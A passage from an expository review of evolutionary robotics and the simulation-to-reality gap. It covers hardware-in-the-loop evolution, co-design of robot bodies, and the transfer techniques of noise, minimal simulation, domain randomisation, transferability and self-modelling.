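Brodbeck and colleagues call their method model-free because no physics simulator contributed to the scores, but a simple geometric model helped decide which designs the arm built. The program rejected a design if, at any stage of assembly, its centre of mass came within 8 mm of the edge of its base. It also rejected designs that were too heavy for the gripper or whose moving parts would collide. These checks rejected about 19% of random mutations for one-cube robots and 55% for three-cube robots.

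A check like this can exclude good robots, though it cannot make a bad one score well. For the last experiment, the researchers switched off the checks for balance and collisions, and a person steadied any wobbly robots during assembly. The population then had more varied bodies than in any other experiment, and the search was still finding new kinds of successful body in the last generation.

The experiment avoided the reality gap because every score came from a real robot on a real floor. Some of the robots may have needed an effect that simulators leave out, since simulators handle soft surfaces such as carpet and foam badly. This remains unclear because Brodbeck and colleagues did not simulate the winners' motion, and when they studied four successful robots more closely, they kept each on the surface where it had evolved.

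### Legs evolved at two voltages

A 2018 experiment by Nygaard and colleagues comes closest to showing that a robot's evolved body depended on a physical condition. The search varied the lengths of the upper and lower leg segments of a four-legged robot, along with eight gait parameters, such as step length and how far the robot leaned away from a lifted leg. It selected for robots that were fast, steady or a mixture of the two.

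The researchers ran the search three times with the motors at 14.8 volts and three times at 12 volts, with 192 tests at each voltage. The lower voltage reduced the motors' speed and turning force by about 20%, much as a draining battery might. In each test, the robot walked forwards up to 1.5 metres and then back. A person had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen or strayed too far.

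The researchers then took five designs that had evolved at 14.8 volts and tested each one ten times at both voltages.

| Speed at 14.8 V (m/min) | Speed at 12 V (m/min) | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 | −1.9% |
| 2.80 | 2.62 | −6.5% |
| 5.54 | 4.54 | −18.0% |
| 7.15 | 4.60 | −35.7% |
| 8.96 | 5.59 | −37.6% |

The fast gaits depended on the higher voltage and became unstable without it, making the robot stumble or miss steps. The slow gaits hardly needed it, and the two slowest became slightly steadier without it. These measurements are fairly reliable, because repeated tests at 14.8 volts gave scores close to the single scores from the original search.

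Robots that evolved at 14.8 volts also had longer legs, using on average 50% of the available leg extension, while those that evolved at 12 volts used 35%. Nygaard and colleagues compare a shorter leg to a lower gear, which gives up speed for force, so shorter legs suit weaker motors. This explanation fits the overall leg length but not the upper segment, which was generally longer at the lower voltage.

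The statistical evidence for this change is weaker than it looks. The published test treats the 24 final designs at each voltage as independent, but they came from only three runs and many were presumably related. It also finds the combination of leg lengths that best separates the two groups, then tests whether the groups differ on that combination. Even random groups would tend to look different on a measure chosen this way.

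The practical benefit of evolving the designs again at 12 volts seems modest. The new designs reached just over 6 metres a minute, while the fastest of the old designs reached 5.59 at the same voltage. However, the new gaits may have been steadier.

Simulators often leave out falling voltage, and this search adapted to it without anyone writing an equation for it. Layzell's gate depended on something nobody had noticed, but here the researchers chose the voltage themselves. The motors' published specifications gave its effect on speed and force, so the researchers could easily have added it to a simulator.

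The Oslo team later evolved the same robot in different physical environments. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* reports that both body and gait adapted to conditions that would have been very hard or impossible to simulate. That is a good reason to evolve robots on hardware, but it would take a further comparison to show that a particular design needed something a simulator lacked. One drawback, noted in *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020), is that the motors may need far more power than a good gait requires, so that the robot can endure bad combinations of body and gait.

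### What so few trials can show

Evolved robots may have shown less dependence on unmodelled effects than evolved circuits partly because so few robot designs have been tested physically. Thompson's tone discriminator took about 200,000 physical tests to reach output that looked perfect. Suppose that a useful effect turns up in one random design in 10,000, as the simulator bug did in the earlier example. A search of 200,000 designs would almost certainly find it. A search of 1,240 designs, the total for both runs of the nine-legged robot, would have about a 12% chance, and a search of 192 designs about 2%.

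These odds are again only a rough guide, because evolution does not sample at random. But a search that improves in small steps needs enough generations to make progress. Thompson's circuit needed about 4,100, whereas the quadruped had eight and the glued robots had ten.

The robot searches also had less freedom than Thompson's program, which could set 1,800 bits in almost any way. For the quadruped, Nygaard and colleagues supplied a regular crawling gait that lifted one leg at a time, and the search adjusted ten numbers. This helped the robot walk from the start and made it possible to evolve within 192 tests, but it also ruled out most of the stranger ways to move. The lack of a clear case among these robots is therefore weak evidence that whole robots cannot exploit unmodelled effects, and it is even weaker evidence for a robot that can run many thousands of trials with fewer restrictions.

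### Robots made from other robots

A robot that kept changing its body while it worked could eventually run that many trials. It would need hardware that can rearrange itself, a program that chooses the changes, and a score for how well each body performs in the real world. Recent self-reconfiguring and modular robots have some of these, but the best-known examples do not combine all three.

The legged "metamachines" from Northwestern University have the most varied bodies. Each module consists of two rigid links joined by a ball that contains a motor, a battery and a small computer. A module can roll, turn and jump by itself, and several can form a larger robot. Yu and colleagues searched for good combinations in simulation. They generated 500,000 random bodies and trained a neural network to describe each with eight numbers. They then used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method,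 to choose which set of eight numbers to try next, based on the results so far. Each new body got its own controller, trained from scratch in the MuJoCo physics engine.

*These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), Northwestern University's publicity article, describes the search differently, as an evolutionary algorithm that mutated designs and bred them together. Either way, every score in the search came from simulation.

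The researchers built three designs that the search had found and one that they had designed by hand. The controllers had trained only on a flat simulated surface, yet all four robots walked outdoors without further training. The three designs from the search also ranked in the same order of speed on a real flat floor as in simulation. That is encouraging, but with only three robots, the order would match by chance one time in six.

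The robots could also keep moving after losing parts. Yu and colleagues trained a controller on simulated examples of the hand-designed robot with one, two or four of its five modules missing. They tested it on the real robot with three kinds of damage absent from its training, and each time the robot moved further than it did with the original controller. The new controller received no signal that modules were missing, and had to detect the damage from how the robot moved. People had changed the robot's body, and the controller responded by changing its behaviour.

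People also decided which robots to build, and Yu and colleagues state that the robots cannot yet attach new modules or rearrange themselves. Northwestern University writes that a severed leg can roll back and rejoin its team, but a person still has to reattach it. Whether it can roll back also depends on the ground, because a single module could roll over concrete and uneven bricks but not grass.

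Columbia University's "robot metabolism" project uses modules called Truss Links, which can join and rearrange themselves into larger structures. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes structures that regained their shape after an impact separated them, and a robot that helped a flat arrangement of links form a tetrahedron. The project aims to build a machine that grows by taking in parts from its surroundings and from other robots.

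In all of the physical experiments, however, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, either by sending commands to chosen links or by starting prewritten scripts. The experiments therefore show that the hardware can mechanically change its own shape, but not that a robot can choose useful changes for itself. They also did not include a search that could have exploited the hardware.

The Oslo quadruped can change its own body, and a program chooses the changes using real-world scores. But the robot can change only the lengths of its leg segments, and the search was done separately in a laboratory and ended before the robot was put to use. Nygaard and colleagues describe the search as a way to adapt to a new setting in advance and did not design it to respond to sudden changes. The mother robot in the glued-cube experiment could vary bodies much more, but it built other robots and never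 altered its own body.

### A proposal for humanoids

In *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement*, Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025) propose that engineers use what a humanoid robot learns with its current body to plan changes to both its body and its controller. The paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiment of its own.

In the proposal, a program would look for

max over ψ of [ max over π of J(π, M_ψ) ], subject to f(ψ) ≤ ε

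where ψ is the body, π is the controller and M_ψ is the task as that body would experience it. J is the reward the controller can expect, f(ψ) is a cost such as the price of parts, and ε is the limit on that cost. The inner search trains a controller for one body, and the outer search then changes the body. Results from earlier bodies could train a model that predicts which changes are worth trying, so the method of improvement might itself improve.

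Liu and colleagues point out that the best result with an adjustable body must be at least as good as the best with a fixed one, because the fixed body is still among the options. But a search may not find the best design. If the score J comes from a simulator, more possible bodies also mean more chances to find one whose score the simulator exaggerates.

As an example of the delays they hope to shorten, they cite the Unitree H1 humanoid, whose arms had only four joints each, which limited what it could do with its hands. The manufacturer took over a year to produce a version with seven joints per arm. Progress doesn't require a full redesign each time, and they suggest starting with a few features that simulators can represent, such as limb lengths.

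Liu and colleagues want programs to screen designs in simulation first, including for sensitivity to simulator artefacts. Engineers would then test the most promising designs on hardware before anyone uses them. This process would not let a humanoid rebuild itself at work.

Liu and colleagues also give reasons for leaving the body alone. With a standard body, laboratories can share data and controllers, robots are cheaper to make and maintain, and evidence about their safety accumulates. Just lengthening a humanoid's thighs would shift its weight and alter how it balances. They acknowledge that a new body can fail in new ways, and they list safety certification for robots whose bodies change among the unsolved long-term problems.

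## When a search can find an effect its simulator lacks

Rosser and colleagues' wing simulator left out wake capture, the extra lift that a flapping wing can gain from air its previous stroke disturbed. If two wings have the same simulated lift but one has a shape that would catch more of the disturbed air, both get the same fitness, so selection cannot favour the better wing.

A search run entirely in simulation cannot select a design for an effect that the simulator's equations do not imply. Suppose a simulator used to evolve wings leaves out disturbed air. If the search ran twice with the same random numbers, once in the real world and once in a world where disturbed air settles instantly, the computer would do the same arithmetic and produce the same wings. The search therefore cannot have chosen a wing for its ability to catch disturbed air.

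A design may still use the missing effect by accident. For example, the search might keep a wing because it needs little power, and the same shape might also catch disturbed air, which people would discover only after building the wing.

A simulated search is unlikely to pick a gait that uses a rare effect the simulator lacks. Suppose one gait in 10,000 uses an effect that adds 1,000 mm to the distance the real robot travels but nothing to the simulated distance. A simulated search of 100,000 random gaits will include about ten such gaits. But if simulated scores are unrelated to the effect, the chance that the winner uses it is one in 10,000. If the search scored every gait on the real robot, one of the ten would almost certainly win.

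Mutations that leave the score unchanged can also move a population towards an unmodelled effect. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a trait that works only if two bits are both 1. Changing 00 to 01 doesn't affect the score, but it leaves the design one mutation away from 11. In a simulator that lacks the effect, 11 scores no better than 01, so later mutations can undo it without lowering the score.

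Eiben describes mixed populations in which simulated and physical robots can have offspring together. In these populations, selection in simulation doesn't preserve a gene whose real-world benefit depends on an effect the simulator lacks. If every robot started with such a gene and each offspring had a 2% chance of losing it, only about 13% of the population would still have it after 100 generations of purely simulated scoring.

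### Open-ended search in a simulator

Novelty search, a common form of open-ended search, keeps designs that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they get closer to a goal. As Taylor (2018) points out in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, somebody still has to supply the calculation that measures novelty. In a simulator, that measure compares simulated behaviour. If the simulator leaves out disturbed air, a wing that would catch it in reality behaves just like one that would not, so novelty search does not favour it.

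Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty. Among virtual creatures, a limb of a new length is exploratory, legs in a population that had only slithered are expansive, and flight in a population that had only moved on the ground is transformational. Competition between species and changes that organisms make to their surroundings can keep evolution going indefinitely, but Taylor argues that they only explore an existing set of possibilities.

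A simulator's physics can allow so many behaviors that no search would ever find them all, so an open-ended search could surprise its programmers for years without any new physics. Creatures might well evolve flight in a simulator that calculates air resistance, but they could not in one that treats air as empty space.

Some systems also invent their own tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), large AI models write the code for new tasks, including the surroundings and the reward. *OMNI-EPIC* acknowledges that the simulation platform limits what the system can create, and suggests letting the system modify existing simulators or write new ones, since code in a general programming language can in principle produce any computable environment.

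A language model that had learned about flapping flight from its training text could add the effects of disturbed air to a wing simulator. But that knowledge would come from people who had studied real wings. If the model wrote a false equation instead, the search would favor designs that exploited it, because nothing in the loop would check the new simulator against the real world.

More varied bodies and tasks make it more likely that a robot will accidentally use an effect the simulator lacks, provided someone builds many of the evolved designs. They also take the search into conditions where the simulator may be less accurate, which gives the search more simulator errors to exploit.

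### New kinds of sensor

Bird and Layzell make the stronger claim that it is "practically impossible" to simulate the evolution of a new kind of sensor, one that responds to something the organism or machine did not use before. Their example from nature is a bone that was once part of fish gills, later supported the jaw, and eventually became part of the mammalian ear.

To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes it. Including every stimulus that might matter would take far too much computation, so the programmer includes those that seem relevant. This choice fixes the range of possible sensors before the search begins. Bird and Layzell conclude that a device can develop a truly new sensor only under three conditions:

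- It is in the physical world.
- Its parts have no fixed roles.
- Its parts are sensitive to many kinds of influence.

They knew of only two such devices, the evolved radio and one that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Iron threads grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where there was none. When the device did what Pask wanted, he rewarded it with more current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day, he trained one to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. The dish needed no microphone because vibrations affected the growth of the threads. Other versions detected magnetism or acidity. Pask was training a single device rather than evolving a population, but the threads developed by trial and error.

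Taylor (2021) gives a similar explanation in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building*. Objects in a simulation usually obey only one class of physical laws, whereas a real component has mechanical, electrical and chemical properties. Evolution may select the component for one property and later use another.

Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003) are more cautious in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. They compare a machine's basic parts to letters, and say that a simulated search can spell new words with the letters it has, while Pask's device added a new letter. They call it "undecided and controversial" whether pure computation could add one too. They also note that no robot had yet built its own sensors.

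### Unplanned uses inside a simulator

A simulated part can have several kinds of properties if a programmer provides for them. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) explains that Sims's creatures could not evolve new sensors because only their limbs were physical objects in the simulated world. Their sensors and motors were ready-made components. In a simulator that modeled both light and mechanics, a part that evolved as a muscle might happen to respond to light, and later generations could use it as a simple eye.

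Bird and Layzell anticipated this objection. They accept that such a sensor might be new to the creature, but argue that the creature would only be choosing from stimuli the programmer had listed. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new, but neither suggests that a creature could evolve an eye in a simulator without light.

Simulated evolution can find uses that nobody planned. Thompson, for example, evolved a simulated oscillator to produce a slow rhythm. After 40 generations, the output of the best network of logic gates was about 4,500 times slower than that of the best random network at the start. The network combined rapid trains of pulses with slightly different frequencies. Two trains at 18.000 and 18.004 MHz, for instance, drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second. Nobody had programmed this effect, known as beating, but it follows from the gates' delays.

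Miller and Hartmann, in *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, deliberately gave simulated gates individual flaws. The output of each gate was

y = a(1 − c) + bc + mr

where a and b are two inputs, c is a third input that selects between them, and m sets the size of the flaws. In one experiment, each gate had its own random value of r between −1 and 1, which stayed the same throughout the search. Signals inside the circuit could take any value, and the program rounded only the final outputs to 0 or 1.

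Suppose m is 0.4 and a signal of 0 passes through two gates with r values of 0.9 and 0.5. The first gate adds 0.36 and the second adds 0.2, so the signal reaches 0.56, which rounds to 1. Neither flaw alone would have changed the result. In some runs, evolution exploited flaws like these to multiply two 2-bit numbers with only six gates, while perfect gates appear to need at least seven.

These experiments show that a simulator can contain effects its programmer never thought of, as long as its equations imply them. For example, if someone simulated the air around a wing as a fluid, the wing would leave disturbed air behind it even if the programmer had never heard of wake capture.

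Simulating physics in detail takes a lot of computation, however. Thompson wrote that designing his tone discriminator on paper would have required coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. The programmer also needs to know which details to include. Bird and Layzell's simulated oscillator failed even when they included all the stray capacitance they expected. Their claim of practical impossibility is therefore more convincing for a circuit that might respond to anything in a laboratory than for a wing, because engineers can simulate the air around a wing, although slowly.

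### Simulators corrected from real data

Real measurements can add a missing effect to a simulator. Sofge and colleagues describe an early system by Grefenstette and Ramsey in which a robot carried a continuously running simulator. The robot's controller evolved in this simulator while the system adjusted the simulator's parameters to match reality more closely.

Calibrating a simulator can only partly make up for an effect it lacks. A more flexible correction, such as a neural network trained on the simulator's errors, could represent the effect itself. Selection in simulation could then favour designs that use the effect.

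But the effect has to appear in the data first. If every recorded wing flapped too slowly for disturbed air to matter, the corrected simulator would still leave out the air's effect. Once a real wing happens to use the effect and the correction captures it, the search can try thousands of simulated variations on that wing.

### Conditions for discovery

A search can discover an effect that its simulator lacks only if scores from physical tests influence which designs survive. Testing the winners afterwards is not enough unless someone uses the results to start another search, for example by building ten winners and breeding from the best.

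The search must also be able to vary something that interacts with the effect. For example, a gait search with a fixed stepping frequency cannot match that frequency to the springiness of the legs.

The effect has to be reasonably steady while the search runs. The radio signals in Bird and Layzell's laboratory had to stay steady for only two milliseconds within a test, but they had to be present in test after test. If they had been intermittent, a circuit that depended on them would often have scored badly, and the search would probably have dropped it.

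Finally, the score has to reward partial use of the effect, unless the search is likely to find a complete solution by luck. Thompson's pass-or-fail scoring did not work, and Layzell had to reward noise before any circuit would oscillate. If an effect helps only when 20 bits are all correct, a random design has about a one in a million chance of getting them right. But a search can usually find all 20 within a few hundred tests if each correct bit raises the score a little.

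An open-ended search on real equipment can quickly reveal an effect that a simulator lacks, as a chemistry experiment shows. *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory robot that mixed four oils into droplets and filmed how fast they moved and how often they divided. Its program had no final goal. For each test, it picked a random target for speed and division, then tried the recipe that earlier results suggested would come closest.

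The researchers ran the program three times, with 1,000 experiments in each run. In the third run, unlike the first two, no droplet moved faster than 5 mm/s. After checking the chemicals, the equipment and the software, they suspected the room's temperature, which nobody had recorded or controlled. They then repeated the experiment at two temperatures. The program found an average of 395 recipes for fast-moving droplets at 27.0°C and 93 at 22.6°C. Choosing recipes at random found about 29 at the higher temperature and 19 at the lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

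The program exposed the temperature effect because it tested many more of the lively droplets, which temperature changed most. It was not searching for the effect and could not identify it. A droplet simulator without temperature could not have shown the effect, however long the program ran.

### How many physical tests

Thompson's search for a tone discriminator used 250,000 physical tests, which alone took about 14 and a half days. Searches on real robots have been far smaller. A search that draws n random designs has an even chance of finding an effect that occurs in about one in 1.4n designs.

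| Search | What varied | Designs tested | Rarest effect with an even chance of turning up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | Circuit | 250,000 | 1 design in 361,000 |
| Nine-legged robot, two runs | Gait | 1,240 | 1 in 1,790 |
| Glued robots, five experiments | Body, sometimes also motor commands | 500 | 1 in 720 |
| Oslo quadruped, one voltage | Leg lengths and gait | 192 | 1 in 280 |

The last column is again only a rough guide, but the differences are very large. Simulated tests do not make up for these differences. In Mouret and colleagues' mixed search, only the ten or so real tests could reveal an effect the simulator lacked.

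Giving a robot 250,000 one-minute tests would take 174 days of continuous walking. If each test needed a new body, and each body took the 12 hours that Eiben assumed, making them one after another would take about 342 years. Wear or breakage could also remove an effect before the search found a way to use it.

### Learning and rebuilding at work

A robot that keeps learning after it is built also keeps collecting real scores. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) suggests that if 100 trials were enough for a new robot to learn to control its body, it could finish learning in an afternoon. The paper's experiments are simulated, and 100 trials would rarely uncover an unusual effect. But a robot that scored one attempt a minute for eight hours a day would reach 250,000 attempts in about 17 months. A hundred robots that shared their results would need just over five days.

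Sharing results also changes which effects the robots can learn to use. If all 100 have the same flaw in their motors, a controller that exploits it will do well on every robot. But a controller that relies on one robot's loose joint will fail on the other 99, even though that robot could come to depend on the looseness if it learned alone.

Self-reconfiguring robots can try new bodies much faster than a factory can build them. The Oslo quadruped can go from its shortest legs to its longest in about two minutes. A robot that could rearrange its modules would have many more options, and some arrangements might create interactions that nobody intended, such as a motor whose electrical noise reaches a nearby sensor. Such interactions are less likely with ready-made modules because, unlike Layzell's bare transistors, their sensors and motors have fixed roles and engineers can shield them from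 each other.

Nygaard and colleagues point out that a robot that evolves where it works avoids any mismatch between the laboratory and the workplace. But *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* observes that the best solutions often exploit peculiarities of the environment, so the robot can also adapt to quirks of its workplace. Conditions there vary more than in a laboratory, which makes the robot less likely to depend on something brief, such as a passing radio signal. It can still depend on a sloping floor or a worn hinge, because these affect every trial.

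How the robot scores its work also matters. If a delivery robot records only whether a parcel arrived, using the sloping floor slightly better will seldom change its score, whereas even a small saving improves the score if the robot records the time or battery charge each delivery took.

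## Making simulated designs work when built

Engineers seldom know all the ways their simulator is wrong, but they can make its errors harder to exploit. The oldest method is to add noise.

### How much noise to add

A real robot's sensors and motors fluctuate constantly. In a simulator without this noise, a controller can come to rely on readings that no real sensor would repeat exactly. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulator needs in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, using equations fitted to measurements of the real one. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or approach a light under different amounts of simulated noise, then loaded the networks onto the robot. Behaviour transferred best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

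Extra noise in the simulator did not make controllers more likely to work on the real robot, because evolution can exploit excess noise like any other simulator artefact. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) recalls that some controllers evolved to use the noise, and that these were reliable in simulation but "failed miserably" on the robot. As a hypothetical example, a simulated robot stuck facing a corner might wait for a random jolt to turn it, while a real robot with quieter sensors would stay stuck.

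According to Jakobi, this happened because the extra noise was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. To prevent that, some trials must have little noise and others a lot.

Simulated noise on the sensors and motors also has to resemble real noise. Adding independent noise to each sensor leaves out fluctuations that the sensors share, as Meeden showed with two light sensors. Adding noise also does little about errors in the simulator's physics. Hasselmann and colleagues tested nine neural-network methods that had noise in the simulator, and all nine still did badly on real robots.

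### Minimal simulations

Jakobi turned the idea of varying things between trials into a general method, the minimal simulation. The designer first chooses the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. The simulator models these interactions, which Jakobi calls the base set, roughly and changes them slightly in each trial. Everything else in the simulator is there only to fill gaps, and it changes so much between trials that no controller can rely on it.

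Each fitness score is an average over several trials. A controller that does well in all of them must rely on the base set alone and tolerate errors in how the simulator models that set. Jakobi hypothesized that such a controller will work on the real robot however crude the simulator is. If the designer adds too much variation, the search will fail to find a reliable controller.

To test this, Jakobi evolved controllers for a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator moved the robot down one endless corridor, then placed it in the middle of a second, at right angles to the first. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the simulated sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others, and random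 in the rest.

The program also varied the corridors' width from 13 to 23 cm, the length of the first corridor, the length of the lit stretch and the robot's starting angle. It altered the base set by making the wheels run slightly fast or slow and changing the range over which the infrared sensors responded. The whole simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

Reliable controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a computer of the time. The same trials on a real robot would have taken over 17 months. Jakobi loaded one controller onto a Khepera and ran it 60 times in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the right way every time, even in the 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any in the simulation. The test covered only one controller, on a small robot slow enough that momentum matters little.

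A second experiment allows a comparison with evolution in hardware. Researchers at Sussex had evolved controllers directly on a camera-equipped robot that hung from a frame above a black arena. The robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square. After about 36 hours of evolution, the controllers were right about 80% of the time, but only under the room lighting to which evolution had fitted them. They failed if someone opened the blinds or changed the overhead lights, and they failed completely under a set of lamps that flashed at different rates.

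Jakobi's simulation of the same task modelled hardly any optics. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, a point on a black wall could have any value from 0 to 13, and a point on either white shape was 14 or 15. Points on the floor or ceiling could have any value, so the controllers had to ignore them. Controllers evolved in this simulation steered the real robot to the triangle under the flashing lamps. By randomising the right features, the crude simulator avoided a dependence that evolution on the real robot had created.

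### An eight-legged robot

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to a much more complicated machine, an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long with 16 motors. It had to walk forwards, turn away from nearby objects and back away from anything it bumped into. Simulating its full physics would have been very hard, since legs can collide, the belly can drag along the floor and some legs can push forwards while others push backwards. But a robot that walks well does none of these things, so the simulator had to be accurate only for good walking, as long as bad walking scored badly in simulation too.

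The simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of the four legs on that side. The higher a foot was, the less its leg's movement counted. This is physically wrong, because a foot in the air pushes on nothing. But the best way to score well under this rule is to keep the pushing legs firmly down and lift the returning legs as high as possible, which is also a good way for a real robot to walk. The program subtracted points when the robot was unstable or its belly touched the ground.

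The search adjusted 177 numbers in a neural network. Nearly every run produced reliable controllers within about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours and simulated over 11 weeks of walking. Jakobi writes that these controllers made the real robot walk and avoid obstacles satisfactorily. The robot had no sensors to record the position of its legs, so the paper has no measurements of the real gait to compare with the simulated one.

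Randomness played almost no part in this success. Jakobi found no need to vary anything in the simulation, because the fitness test already confined the search to gaits that the simulator handled well. (An early version did contain some randomness by accident. A bug applied the penalty for instability more or less at random, and the controllers still worked on the robot.)

The method depends on the designer knowing what success will look like. Someone who has seen insects walk can say in advance that the belly should stay off the floor and the legs should not hit each other. The first requirement also rules out any unexpected gait that drags the belly and works well. The designer must also spot everything in the simulator that needs randomising, and Jakobi warns that some of it is subtle. Co-design adds to the work because the table of the robot's foot positions was for one body. A search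 that changed the number or length of its legs would need a way to produce a new table for each candidate.

### Domain randomisation

Most robotics researchers now use a related method called domain randomisation, a name that Tobin and colleagues brought into wide use in 2017. They train or evolve a design in many versions of the same simulator. Each trial draws new values for parameters such as friction, the masses of parts, motor strength and the delay between command and movement. The fitness of design x is

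F(x) = average over ξ of J(x, ξ)

where ξ is one set of simulator parameters and J is the score the design gets with it.

Suppose the friction coefficient for each trial is picked at random, with equal probability, from the range 0.3 to 0.7. A fast gait whose feet push sideways with 0.5 times the load on them will slip in half the trials. A slower gait that needs only 0.3 will never slip. The search would choose the fast gait if the coefficient were fixed at 0.6, but the slower gait may have the better average when friction varies.

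An average can still reward an artefact. Suppose one gait covers 780 mm in every trial, and another covers 500 mm but gains an extra 1,000 mm whenever a contact bug occurs. If the bug occurs in 20% of trials, the second gait averages 700 mm and ranks below the first. If it occurs in 40%, the second gait averages 900 mm and ranks above the first, although it would cover only 500 mm on a real robot. Scoring each gait by its worst trial would favour the first in both cases, but it would also reject a good gait for failing under one set of parameters that no real robot will ever meet.

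Randomising does not help against an artefact that benefits a design under every setting. Jakobi's condition is that the different versions of a doubtful feature must have nothing in common that a controller could rely on. Sims's swimmers could still benefit from fast twitching even if the program drew a new time step for each trial. In the earlier example of a 10 Hz movement, halving the time step slowed the false gain in energy but did not stop it.

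Domain randomisation varies only the parameters that the simulator has, though this is sometimes enough to cover a missing effect. A simulator without a battery can still vary the strength of the motors, and a gait that tolerates weak motors will probably tolerate a low battery. But randomisation cannot produce wake capture in a simulator that treats the air as still before every wing stroke. If the simulated joints cannot come apart, the search will not select for stronger ones. Engineers often add random pushes to make up for forces they have left out. These may prepare a robot for a gust of wind, but not for losing a leg.

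### Filtering designs before building them

Engineers can also apply random variation after the search to decide which of the best designs are worth building. Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard did this in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), which describes small living machines made from frog cells. Their evolutionary algorithm arranged two kinds of simulated tissue, passive skin and contracting heart muscle, into bodies that moved.

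The team could choose where the muscle went but not exactly when each part of it would contract. They therefore tested the winning designs again in simulation with random changes to the timing, and dropped those that no longer moved as intended. They also removed shapes that would be too hard to make with the available methods. Biologists then used microsurgery to build some of the remaining designs from frog embryo cells, and compared their movement with the simulation. When a design could not be built or did not work, the team could add a constraint to the next search.

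Filtering takes less computation than randomising every trial of the search, since only the winners need the extra tests. But a filter can only reject designs, so if every body the search produced needs perfect timing, none will survive. The filter also runs in the same simulator, so a design will pass if it relies on a simulator error that the random changes don't affect.

Recent co-design studies often build a few of the best simulated designs and accept some loss of performance. The robot hand that Guo and colleagues evolved in 2026 kept only 38% of its simulated turning speed on real objects, but it was still the fastest hand of its kind. A design can remain useful after a loss that large if its task allows degrees of success and its simulated performance was high enough to begin with, whereas a robot that has to get over a wall fails if it gets only partway.

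### Searching where the simulator is reliable

Randomising requires someone to decide what to vary. The transferability approach, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed, uses a few real tests to find out which designs the simulator predicts well. They started from the idea that high simulated fitness and good transfer often conflict, so they made transfer a separate objective. For each design x, the search tries to

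maximise F(x) and minimise D̂(x)

where F is the simulated fitness and D̂ is the predicted disparity, meaning how far the real behaviour will differ from the simulated one. A further objective rewards designs that behave differently from the rest of the population, to keep the search from settling too early.

The true disparity is known only for the few designs that have run on the robot. For the others, a statistical model predicts it from features of the simulated behaviour, such as how much the body bounces. Suppose two gaits have been tested on the robot, a smooth one with a disparity of 50 mm and a bouncy one with a disparity of 900 mm. If a new gait is three times as close to the smooth gait as to the bouncy one in these features, a simple model would weight the two results three to one and predict a disparity of about 260 mm. Each further test on the robot improves the model.

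The search does not combine the objectives into one score. Leaving diversity aside, it discards a design only if another is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Imagine these three gaits:

| Gait | Simulated distance (mm) | Predicted disparity (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,290 | 880 |
| B | 1,000 | 100 |
| C | 900 | 200 |

Gait C drops out because B goes further and has a smaller disparity. A and B both stay, and at the end an engineer would choose B for the real robot.

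Koos and colleagues tried the approach on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged robot that had to walk. About ten physical tests were enough to find controllers that worked well on each. Good gaits chosen this way for the four-legged robot performed much as the simulator predicted, unlike the gait that scored best in simulation alone.

The approach works without anyone knowing what is wrong with the simulator. Ten tests may be enough for a gait controlled by a few numbers, but they cannot reveal much about a large range of designs. A bug that affects one gait in 10,000 will probably not appear in any of the ten. If a gait that triggers the bug otherwise looks smooth, the model will predict that it transfers well. In co-design, every real test may also require building a new body.

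The search also avoids designs that work better in reality than in the simulator, which is a less obvious drawback. Of the flapping wings that Rosser and colleagues built, the best was EV-C, with a simulated lift of 2.9 g and a real lift of 10.1 g. If disparity is the size of the difference between simulated and real lift, EV-C's is 7.2 g, nearly as large as the 9.5 g of EV-M, which produced far less lift than predicted. A search for high simulated lift and low disparity would prefer EV-G, with 8.0 g simulated and 7.2 g real. EV-G is a decent wing and a safe choice, but the search would have passed over EV-C, whose extra lift probably came from an effect that the simulator lacked.

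### A robot that modelled itself

Real tests can also show how to correct the simulator. In *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson had a robot correct its own. The four-legged robot started with no information about how its parts were connected. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then evolved simulated bodies, with the parts connected in different ways, to find ones that tilted the same way when they made the same movement.

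Several different candidate bodies could usually explain the first recordings, so the program looked for the movement for which their predictions differed most. If two candidates predicted tilts of 5 and 6 degrees for one movement, only a very precise sensor could tell them apart, but if they predicted 3 and 20 degrees for another, even a poor sensor could show which was wrong. The robot made the chosen movement, and the program evolved new candidates to fit all the recordings so far.

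After a limited number of these movements, the program evolved a gait in the best simulated body and ran it on the real robot. The researchers then removed part of one leg. The robot repeated the process, arrived at a simulated body with a shorter leg, and evolved a different gait for it.

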